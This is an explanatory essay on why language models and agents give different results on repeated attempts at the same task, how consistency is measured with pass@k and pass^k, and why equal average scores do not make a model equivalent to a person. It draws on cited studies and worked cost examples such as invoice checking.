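# Variance and reliability of frontier language models across repeated tasks, and what they mean for comparing models with people

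## Why the same model gives different results on the same task

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and to software that lets it act over many steps. An agent can repair a program or process a refund, for example. Researchers compare models with one another and with people by giving them a fixed list of tasks and counting successes. Each complete try at a task, called an attempt or run, starts with no memory of earlier ones. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Models often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, and a success rate alone does not show how often that happens.

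Suppose two agents both score 80% on the same 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20, while the erratic agent has a 0.8 probability of solving any task, independently on every attempt. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the steady agent succeeds all eight times on 80 tasks. The erratic agent does so on about 17, because 0.8⁸ is 0.168. Researchers write this probability, that all k attempts succeed, as pass^k. The erratic agent would also solve practically all 100 tasks at least once, while the steady agent would still solve only 80.

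A single average score doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time or fails unpredictably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that if an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, people can take over those tasks and leave it the rest. They can't divide the work this way if its failures are unpredictable. Real models rarely fit either pattern exactly, but a similar contrast appears in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software. An Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best single-run score, 0.80, but Qwen's results varied so much over its three runs that its best result was a poor guide to the next.

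### Drawing one token at a time

A model produces an answer one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network processes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

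A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so that a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variation in agents, work through a toy case: a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

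| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the agent chooses a move other than its highest-scoring one more than a third of the time, and it turns the customer down about one time in fifty.

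The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Someone who controlled the seed, the model, the software and the hardware could replay a run exactly. Customers of a commercial service usually control only some of these.

In a chat, a different token may change only the phrasing, but an agent turns its text into actions, and the result of each action is added to the text that the next action is based on. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens, but the agent then works with a different set of customers.

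Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how early repeated attempts at the same task diverge. They tested three open-weight coding models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), each in two different sets of agent software and at two temperature settings. They ran every combination ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, at temperature 1, the median split came at the fifth token. The benchmark score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used. Results on individual tasks can vary far more than this, because the score is an average over 500 tasks, and a task that flips from failure to success cancels one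 that flips the other way.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

When a user sets the temperature to zero, the software stops sampling at random and takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always give the same output, but often it doesn't. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, setting the temperature to zero moved the median point where DeepSWE-preview's runs split from token 5 to token 56, but did not reduce the run-to-run spread in scores for any of the models.

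In one of their cases, a late split still led to one run failing and the other succeeding. The task was to change a component of the web framework Django so that a program could loop over its pages. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature zero, matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with "search for" the relevant class and the other with "check" the source code. The first run then looked only inside a file whose location it had assumed, put its patch in the wrong place and broke the program. The other looked through the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

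The same model can give different results on the same task because of how computers do arithmetic. They store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Every step of a language model involves a great many such sums.

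The best-known account of why the order of the sums changes between runs is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. It attributes the change to batch size. A server saves time by processing requests from many users together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's request goes through slightly different arithmetic depending on how many other requests are processed with it. The paper rejects the popular explanation that the order changes because thousands of parallel processor cores finish at unpredictable times. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor returns exactly the same bits every time.

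The tiny discrepancy usually changes nothing, since the highest-scoring token stays the highest. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Under one hardware configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each case, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

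To measure this effect, He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later. The team then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

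The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the improved deterministic version. The team had made little effort to optimise it, so the gap is probably wider than it needs to be. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), software for serving models had begun to adopt deterministic kernels by September 2026.

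Whether these numerical flips change results or only wording seems to depend largely on the task. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is fewer than three problems; on a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Higher-precision arithmetic brought both close to zero. For newer models and short coding tasks, the flips can be harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), 50 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero produced between 3 and 10 distinct outputs per condition, which differed in variable names, spacing and comments but not in the feature under test.

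On longer tasks, the same model can give different results even at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, compared two runs of the same coding model at that setting, under conditions that were identical up to the end of the first attempt. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. The same happened with a second model, GLM-5, on 104 of 820 tasks. In the same comparison, the steady agent's results would differ on no tasks and the erratic one's on 32%, so these models fall somewhere between the two. The comparison is loose because the share of tasks that can change result depends on the average success rate.

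For many current models, the provider does not offer temperature zero. OpenAI's reasoning models, including the whole GPT-5 family, do not support a temperature setting, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) confirmed with a test request to GPT-5.5 in June 2026. Amazon's Bedrock service rejects the setting for Claude Opus 4.8. Users may not lose much by this. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured a capacity limit five times in each of ten models, and the nine without a temperature control were at least as stable as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero.

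### Repeatable but brittle

Suppose a provider installs batch-invariant kernels, and its model now returns the same answer to the same prompt every time. It will return a wrong answer just as faithfully. Greedy decoding can even lower the success rate: in one of the two sets of agent software that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, averaged over ten runs each. (Devstral-2, a stronger model, did about equally well either way.)

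Determinism also does not guarantee the same output when a prompt differs by one word, because the changed prompt is a new input and produces new scores at every step. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a customer who writes "I want to cancel my subscription" and gets help, and another who writes "please end my plan" and does not. An agent could behave this way on every one of a million reruns. It would be perfectly consistent, meaning that repeated attempts at the identical task give the same result, right or wrong, but it would lack robustness, which means getting the same results when the wording or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Reliability, the wider property of succeeding dependably, requires both consistency and robustness, and also that failures be predictable.

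### Variation from outside the model

The wording of a prompt can vary even when nobody intends it to. Two users seldom phrase a request the same way, and the software around an agent may assemble a different prompt on each run, with different retrieved documents or a different list of tools. Websites and databases also change. A page may go down, a record may change, or an updated interface may return the same fields in a new order. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent these changes, so testers who want an exact repeat have to keep the agent's inputs and environment constant, for example by recording what each tool returned and replaying it.

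The test itself can add noise. Benchmarks for customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer, and because that model also samples its tokens, the customer behaves slightly differently on each attempt. Grading can add noise too. A grader that makes the same mistake every time shifts the average without adding spread, but one that accepts only one of two correct solutions can pass one run and fail the next when both are correct. If the grader is a language model, it adds its own variation; *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model-based grading among the practices that wrongly assume greedy decoding is reproducible. Some of the spread that researchers measure with simulated customers and live websites therefore comes from the test rather than the agent.

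Finally, the model itself may change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal note that a provider can update a hosted model or change the machinery behind it. OpenAI's model list includes dated versions, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" alongside plain "gpt-5.5". A dated name helps a researcher keep to one version of the model, but it doesn't prevent variation caused by batching. Careful studies now also record when they collected their data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-5-mini, gives the days in October 2026 on which it ran each part of the study, and warns that the models may change afterwards.

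### Reruns and equivalent versions

Psychologists measure test-retest reliability by giving people the same test twice and comparing the results. They measure parallel-forms reliability by giving a different version written to measure the same thing. Similarly, rerunning an identical task on a language model measures its consistency, while running an equivalent version of the task measures its robustness.

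Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, used both a retest and parallel forms on a single question. They offered models a choice between a gamble, with even odds of 20 game tokens or nothing, and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. They used the answers to work out the sure payment that each model valued the same as the gamble. For the retest, they posed each choice 50 times in the same words. For the parallel forms, they wrote 37 versions that presented the same information differently and 31 that added a sentence that should not affect the choice. They also varied the order of the options, the answer format and whether the choices appeared together or one by one.

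When the same prompt was rerun, Claude Opus 5's valuation had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all stayed below 0.04. A larger standard deviation means less stability, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Presenting the choices together or separately shifted Opus 5's valuation by 1.46 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's valuation did not change with the presentation or with the rewordings in the table, but changing the answer format shifted it by 0.19 tokens, compared with a standard deviation of 0.03 on reruns. Rerunning the same prompt would not have revealed that shift. A preference between gambles has no right answer, so these results don't indicate how often the models would fail at a task.

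It is hard to test people twice on the same problem, because someone who has just solved it remembers the solution. Testers instead write a parallel form, a second version of the test with different but equivalent questions. A model starts each attempt afresh, so testers can give it the identical task a thousand times, and most published figures on variation in models come from such reruns. Comparing one of these figures with a person's scores on two versions of an exam means comparing the model's consistency on identical questions with the person's robustness to changes in the questions.

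## What it would take for a model to be equivalent to a person

Someone who calls a model "human-equivalent" at some kind of work may mean any of four things:

- The model's average score on a test matches people's.
- Its best result matches theirs.
- Its results have the same spread over repeated work, so that its failures are about as frequent, as severe and as easy to foresee as a person's.
- It can take over a person's role with no more supervision than the person needed.

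A model can meet one of these standards but not the others. The steady and erratic agents described earlier both average 80%. Over repeated attempts, the erratic agent achieves better best-case results than the steady one, but an employer would find it harder to delegate a job to it.

### What published definitions require

Most definitions of human equivalence come from the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system about as capable as a person at most kinds of mental work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind position paper, proposed a scale. A "Competent" AGI performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th.

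Ranking a system against people by percentile requires choosing which of its attempts to count. Morris and colleagues lean towards counting the best. They hold that demonstrating an ability is enough, whether or not anyone deploys the system. They also rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures beat what most people can draw, although it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and most users could not get its best results. But they also consider reliability, and reject the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI on the grounds that a model that does mathematics but is "not reliably correct" falls short.

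Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare a system with a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from ones psychologists give people. They divide cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory storage, score each out of 10 and add up the scores. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The total works like an average, and they warn that it can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. It is less clear whether best results count, since the definition does not state whether prompted performance suffices, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation, and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks more effectively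 and cheaply than people. Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to its *Levels of AGI*, also starts from a taxonomy of human cognition.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI for its forecasters as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. This limit doesn't include the wages of anyone who checks the output or the damage from failures. An occupation could also meet the definition while a person was still needed for a tenth of its tasks.

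Few definitions mention reliability outright. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Morris and colleagues quote, requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which comes close to requiring the same spread of results as a person's. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast from the AI Futures project, uses roles instead. It defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers to do so. The company would have to consider how often the AI fails and how much supervision it needs. But it might still choose the AI for its speed alone, so the choice would not prove that the AI is as dependable as the engineers.

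These differences contribute to public disputes. After an essay in *Nature* claimed that AGI had already arrived, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

### An argument from cost

The argument that unreliability limits claims of equivalence has three premises and a conclusion:

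1. To replace a person in a role, a system must do the work at no greater total cost, counting failures and supervision.
2. That cost depends on how the system's results are spread, and not only on their average.
3. At equal averages, models' results are spread differently from those of competent people.
4. So equal averages do not establish that a model is equivalent to a person.

A model whose failures were easier to foresee than a person's would be the better worker at the same average score, so the argument does not show that models are worse. It also does not count against the narrower claim that a model matches people's average score. Premise 3 is an empirical claim and needs data on both people and models. Premise 2 is partly arithmetic.

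### When the average is enough

Suppose a system does N tasks, fails task i with probability q_i, and loses L with each failure. If losses simply add up and nobody checks the work, the expected total loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i L = N\bar{q}L$$

where q̄ is the average failure rate. The individual probabilities have dropped out. Eighty certain successes and 20 certain failures cost the same, on average, as 100 tasks with a 20% risk each. Under these conditions premise 2 is false, and an employer needs only the average.

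Much real work doesn't meet these conditions, because its steps depend on one another. If a job has ten steps that must all be right, and a system gets 98% of steps right, the share of jobs that succeed depends on how the failures are distributed. If each step fails independently, about 82% of jobs succeed (0.98¹⁰). If the failures all fall in the same 2% of jobs, 98% succeed. A test of single steps would give the same score in both cases. The score would also be 98% if the system never failed on nine of the steps and failed a fifth of the time on the tenth. Only 80% of jobs would then succeed, but the employer could give the tenth step to a person.

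Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build an economic model of such chains in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm can have a person do a step, have a person check the AI's output on it, or let the AI run several steps in a row and have a person check only the last. For example, a data scientist puts the same effort into checking a report whether the AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it, but the longer chain is less likely to succeed. Since every check costs money, it can be cheaper to give the AI a step that a person would do better, if the AI is reliable enough on that step. The cost of using a system therefore depends on where its weak steps fall in the sequence.

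Their data fit the model. AI use clusters in consecutive steps far more than chance would produce, both in documented business processes and in US occupations. The business processes are the better evidence, because a language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations. The clustering suggests that the order of steps affects how firms use AI, but it does not measure what unreliability costs them.

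Expensive failures also make the spread matter, though less directly than one might think. If every failure costs the same amount, however large, the formula above still holds. The cost instead raises the success rate that a system needs. If a success earns g and a failure loses L, handing over a task pays only when the probability of success exceeds

$$\frac{L}{g+L}$$

If a failure loses 99 times what a success gains, a system must succeed 99% of the time to break even. A system that succeeds 98% of the time gains 98 units on 100 tasks and loses 198. But if the employer can recognise in advance the two tasks the system would fail, they can withhold those tasks and gain 98 units with no losses. Failures may also differ in severity, but a plain success rate counts a misspelt name and a deleted database as one failure each.

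### Checking 1,000 invoices

An accounts department uses a system that processes invoices with 98% accuracy, so about 20 in every 1,000 are wrong. If the errors are all in one known type of invoice, such as the 20 in foreign currencies, a clerk only has to check those 20. If the errors are scattered, the clerk has to check all 1,000 to find them. At two minutes per invoice, the first check takes 40 minutes and the second takes more than 33 hours. Processing all 1,000 by hand at three minutes each would take 50 hours, so checking for scattered errors uses up two-thirds of the time the system saves.

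The department could also let the errors through. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches every error. Checking an invoice that has a probability q of being wrong pays only if qL is more than $1. For scattered errors q is 0.02, so the department should check only if an average error costs more than $50. Leaving aside the cost of correcting errors, the bill for 1,000 invoices is:

| Cost of one undetected error | Errors in one known type | Scattered errors |
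|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $200 (check none) |
| $50 | $20 | $1,000 (check all or none) |
| $500 | $20 | $1,000 (check all) |

Real systems usually fall somewhere between these cases. If a system flagged 100 invoices as doubtful and all 20 errors were among them, the clerk would have to check those 100. Flagging errors this way requires discrimination, which means that the system's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. In a post introducing their reliability paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that on one of their two benchmarks, most models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

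Scattered errors matter less as accuracy rises. At 99.9%, one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, so the department can skip the checks and lose only $500, even if errors are expensive. Rabanser and his co-authors accept that accuracy could in principle become high enough for unpredictability not to matter. They judge that unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, but they did not measure this threshold.

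A department under pressure may also stop checking when it shouldn't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people verify it, and predicts that firms will deploy unverified work and let hidden risks accumulate rather than slow down. If the accounts department did this, it would save the $1,000 but discover the $500 errors later.

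### What users infer from one success

In the invoice example, the clerk already knows where the errors occur. Users of a general-purpose model have to work this out, often from a handful of answers. We can infer a lot about a person's abilities from a few answers, because someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. Exams rely on this regularity. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways that people do.

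Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answers. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so they steered the survey towards pairs that did, and collected 18,972 examples. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict how people changed their estimates, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight real models.

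The team scored each model by how well these expectations matched its actual answers. They varied the weight on wrong answers to represent users who rely on a model only above a certain level of confidence. A user who needs 99% confidence is like the employer who loses 99 times as much from a failure as they gain from a success. The table shows four of the eight models, and higher scores mean a better match.

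| Model | Score if the user needs 50% confidence | Score if the user needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for users who need 50% confidence and the worst for those who need 99%. The differences in the last column are small and are based on simulated expectations for 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models are also three years old, so we can infer little about current ones from this ranking.

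The logic behind the result does not depend on how old the models are. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the easier single-variable kind. The second model answers more questions correctly, but a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will also give it single-variable ones, so it will make more errors in use than the first.

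People make similar mistakes even when they have money at stake and plenty of feedback. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, and its success was not correlated with how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard.

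In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times between delegating a problem to a person and delegating it to an AI, and saw the result each time. The person succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. On an equal mix, giving the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI yields a 72% success rate, so using the AI for everything was a mistake even though its average was well above the person's. At the end, 34% of participants who had dealt with a human-like AI chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those whose AI was presented as an anonymous "black box". The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

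Strange errors can also drive users away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly good. One group saw errors that a person might have made, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. The other group saw answers that were just as useless but less like a human misunderstanding. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles.

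Later work is consistent with this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users carried expectations from one task to another, as if they had formed a single impression of the AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the economic losses when users can't tell how reliable a model is on a given task and so delegate the wrong tasks, or avoid a useful tool for fear of a rare disaster. These losses belong in the total cost in premise 1, but an average score doesn't include them. Some may be temporary, since users can learn where a model fails if it keeps failing in the same places.

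### Jobs that tolerate failure, and people who fail

Knowing that a model isn't equivalent to a person is a poor guide to how many jobs are safe. Many jobs tolerate failure, and Premise 1 allows for this, because an unreliable system can have the lower total cost where failures cost little. The savings from a cheap enough system can also cover the cost of supervising it. In the invoice example, checking all 1,000 invoices took 33 hours and doing them by hand took 50, so the department needs a third less labour even with the erratic system. The system isn't equivalent to a clerk, since it can't work without one, but a department with three clerks might now manage with two. Demirer and colleagues point out that, in the long run, firms can also regroup tasks into different jobs to suit what AI does well.

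The argument doesn't require perfect consistency, which no person has either. Employers already pay for managers, audits and second signatures because people make mistakes, and premise 1 requires only that a model not add to the total amount of checking. Morris and colleagues make a related point when they say that an AGI need not pass every test, because "individual humans also lack consistent performance across all possible tasks", but they are describing variation from one task to another. Someone who is bad at languages may still keep the books dependably. Premise 3 depends instead on how much competent people vary when they repeat the same task.

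Premise 1 also makes equivalence depend on law and custom. If a hospital must have a doctor sign every report, the doctor's time counts against the AI however good the AI is. Morris and colleagues leave deployment out of their definition for similar reasons. The premise is more defensible if it counts only the supervision needed because of the system's failures.

### The case for a 50% bar

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given probability, measuring the task's length by the time a skilled person would need. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In May 2026, METR's best-known chart, which uses a probability of 50%, showed a horizon of about 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable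 performance", and noted that there were no data for 95% or 99%. The same model's horizon at 80% was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

There is still a good case for the 50% bar where someone checks the output. A reader made it in a comment under Marcus's post: a developer who keeps the successes and discards the rest can gain a great deal from a system that fails half the time, while a company that sends the output straight to customers cannot. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the model succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c hours. Trying the model once, and doing the task by hand if it fails, takes an average of

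$$c + (1-p)T$$

hours. This is less than T whenever c is less than pT. With a one-hour check, a 16-hour task at 50% success takes nine hours on average. If the check takes eight hours, there is no gain.

A 50% bar is also easier to measure. Distinguishing a 99% success rate from a 97% one takes many hundreds of attempts, and tasks with almost no grading errors, because the difference is between one failure in 100 and three. Near 50%, a modest number of attempts produces plenty of successes and failures. A bar that testers can measure well may be more useful for comparing one model with the next than the bar an employer would set, and Marcus himself says the 80% graph has the same general shape. But he is right that a 16-hour horizon at 50% doesn't show that a model could take over an engineer's 16-hour tasks.

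### A draft, a payment, a proof and a drive

For a first draft, a model's average quality may be all that matters, because the writer will rework the text anyway and a bad draft wastes little time. Variation can even help. Rabanser and his co-authors remark that a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible. This applies to ideas and phrasing more than to facts. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which classifies work by its novelty and by how far a machine can check it, puts standard reports among the tasks where a person must review the AI's output. Finding one invented figure in a 40-page report is like finding a scattered error among the invoices.

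Payments require much higher reliability. If automating a payment saves $1 and a wrong payment costs $500, the system has to be right more than 99.8% of the time to break even. According to the results page Princeton hosts for Rabanser's project, the newest models break rules less often than older ones, but incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation. The page calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automation.

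Steady systems are usually preferable, except when the task is to find a mathematical proof in a formal language. Software can easily check every step and rejects any proof with a gap, so an agent that succeeds on a random one attempt in 100 will probably prove the theorem eventually and is more useful than one that consistently fails. Matching people's best results is therefore enough for finding the proof, but a person still has to state the theorem and make sure that the formal version means what was intended. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues more generally that people still have to specify what they want even when checking is perfect.

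Driving leaves no time to check a decision before it takes effect, and a supervisor who has to watch the road saves no labour. An average can still be quite informative, because losses from crashes roughly add up over millions of kilometres. An insurer could therefore compare a fleet of self-driving cars with human drivers by their average loss per kilometre. The share of trips completed would be a bad substitute, because a missed turning and a fatal collision would count the same. It also matters how failures are spread. An operator can keep a car that fails in snow off the road when it snows, but can't do the same for one that fails unpredictably. Cars in a fleet also share software, so one fault can affect thousands of them on the same day. The result of the comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen, and Morris and colleagues suggest people who use modern driver-assistance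 technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

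## How consistency across attempts is measured

To compare the spread of models' results with the spread of people's, testers need several attempts per task and a measure that summarises them. The choice of measure can change which of two models looks more consistent.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The two most common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. pass@k comes from research on code generation, where software can test k candidate programs and keep one that works. pass^k suits jobs in which every attempt needs to succeed, such as handling the same kind of refund for thousands of customers.

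Suppose testers make n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. To estimate pass^k, they take every possible group of k attempts out of the n and find the share of groups that contain only successes. For pass@k, they find the share that contain only failures and subtract it from one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

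Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical task, annotating clinical variants, that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted five times. It scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so n is 5 and c is 3. The five attempts form ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. One pair contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. There are also ten possible groups of three. One group contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.1. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

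Squaring the observed success rate is simpler and gives 0.36 for pass^2 instead of 0.3, but this overestimates pass^2 on average. If a task has a true success probability of 0.5, its true pass^2 is 0.25. Testers who make two attempts will see two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. The squared success rate averages 0.375 over these cases. The formula above gives 1 when both attempts succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25, the true value. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. It can still be very rough for any single task. Five attempts don't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol will always succeed at least once in three, and testers can't estimate pass^8 from them.

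Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers and has to follow company policy. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but pass^k is used well beyond customer service.

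### Repeating one task and doing many

Pass^k is the chance that a model solves the same task k times in a row, averaged across tasks. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of solving one task and a 0.1 probability of solving another. It will solve the easier task five times in a row 59% of the time and the harder one almost never, so its pass^5 is about 30%. People often estimate pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That is the chance of solving k different tasks picked at random. Because tasks differ in difficulty, it can underestimate pass^k, but it never overestimates it.

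In practice, pass@5 and pass^5 differ greatly. Bjarnason and colleagues give both for two of the coding models they ran ten times on 500 tasks. The columns marked "if equal" show what the values would be if every task were equally difficult for the model.

| Model | Average success rate | pass^5 | pass^5 if equal | pass@5 | pass@5 if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 52.9% | 87.9% |
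| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

DeepSWE-preview solves the same task five times in a row about 30 times as often as expected from its average. It also benefits much less from retries than expected, because it will fail many of the tasks however often it tries. Devstral-2, in the other set of agent software, gained the most from retries in the study, rising 24.9 points from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between the best and worst cases is wider, with pass@5 and pass^5 37.4 points apart for DeepSWE-preview, although the paper's introduction gives that gap as 24.9 points.

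pass^k doesn't measure consistency alone. A model that always fails is perfectly consistent and has a pass^k of zero. One way to separate the two is to divide pass^k by pass@k, which gives the share of the tasks a model can solve at all that it solves every time. For k = 5, this is 29% for DeepSWE-preview and 64% for Devstral-2. The ratio falls as k rises, so it is only useful for comparing models at the same k.

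### Variation between tasks and within them

Statisticians have an older way to separate ability from consistency. If a model solves task i with probability p_i, and p̄ is the average over N tasks, the total variance of its yes-or-no results has two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{between tasks, }\sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within tasks, }\sigma_w^2}$$

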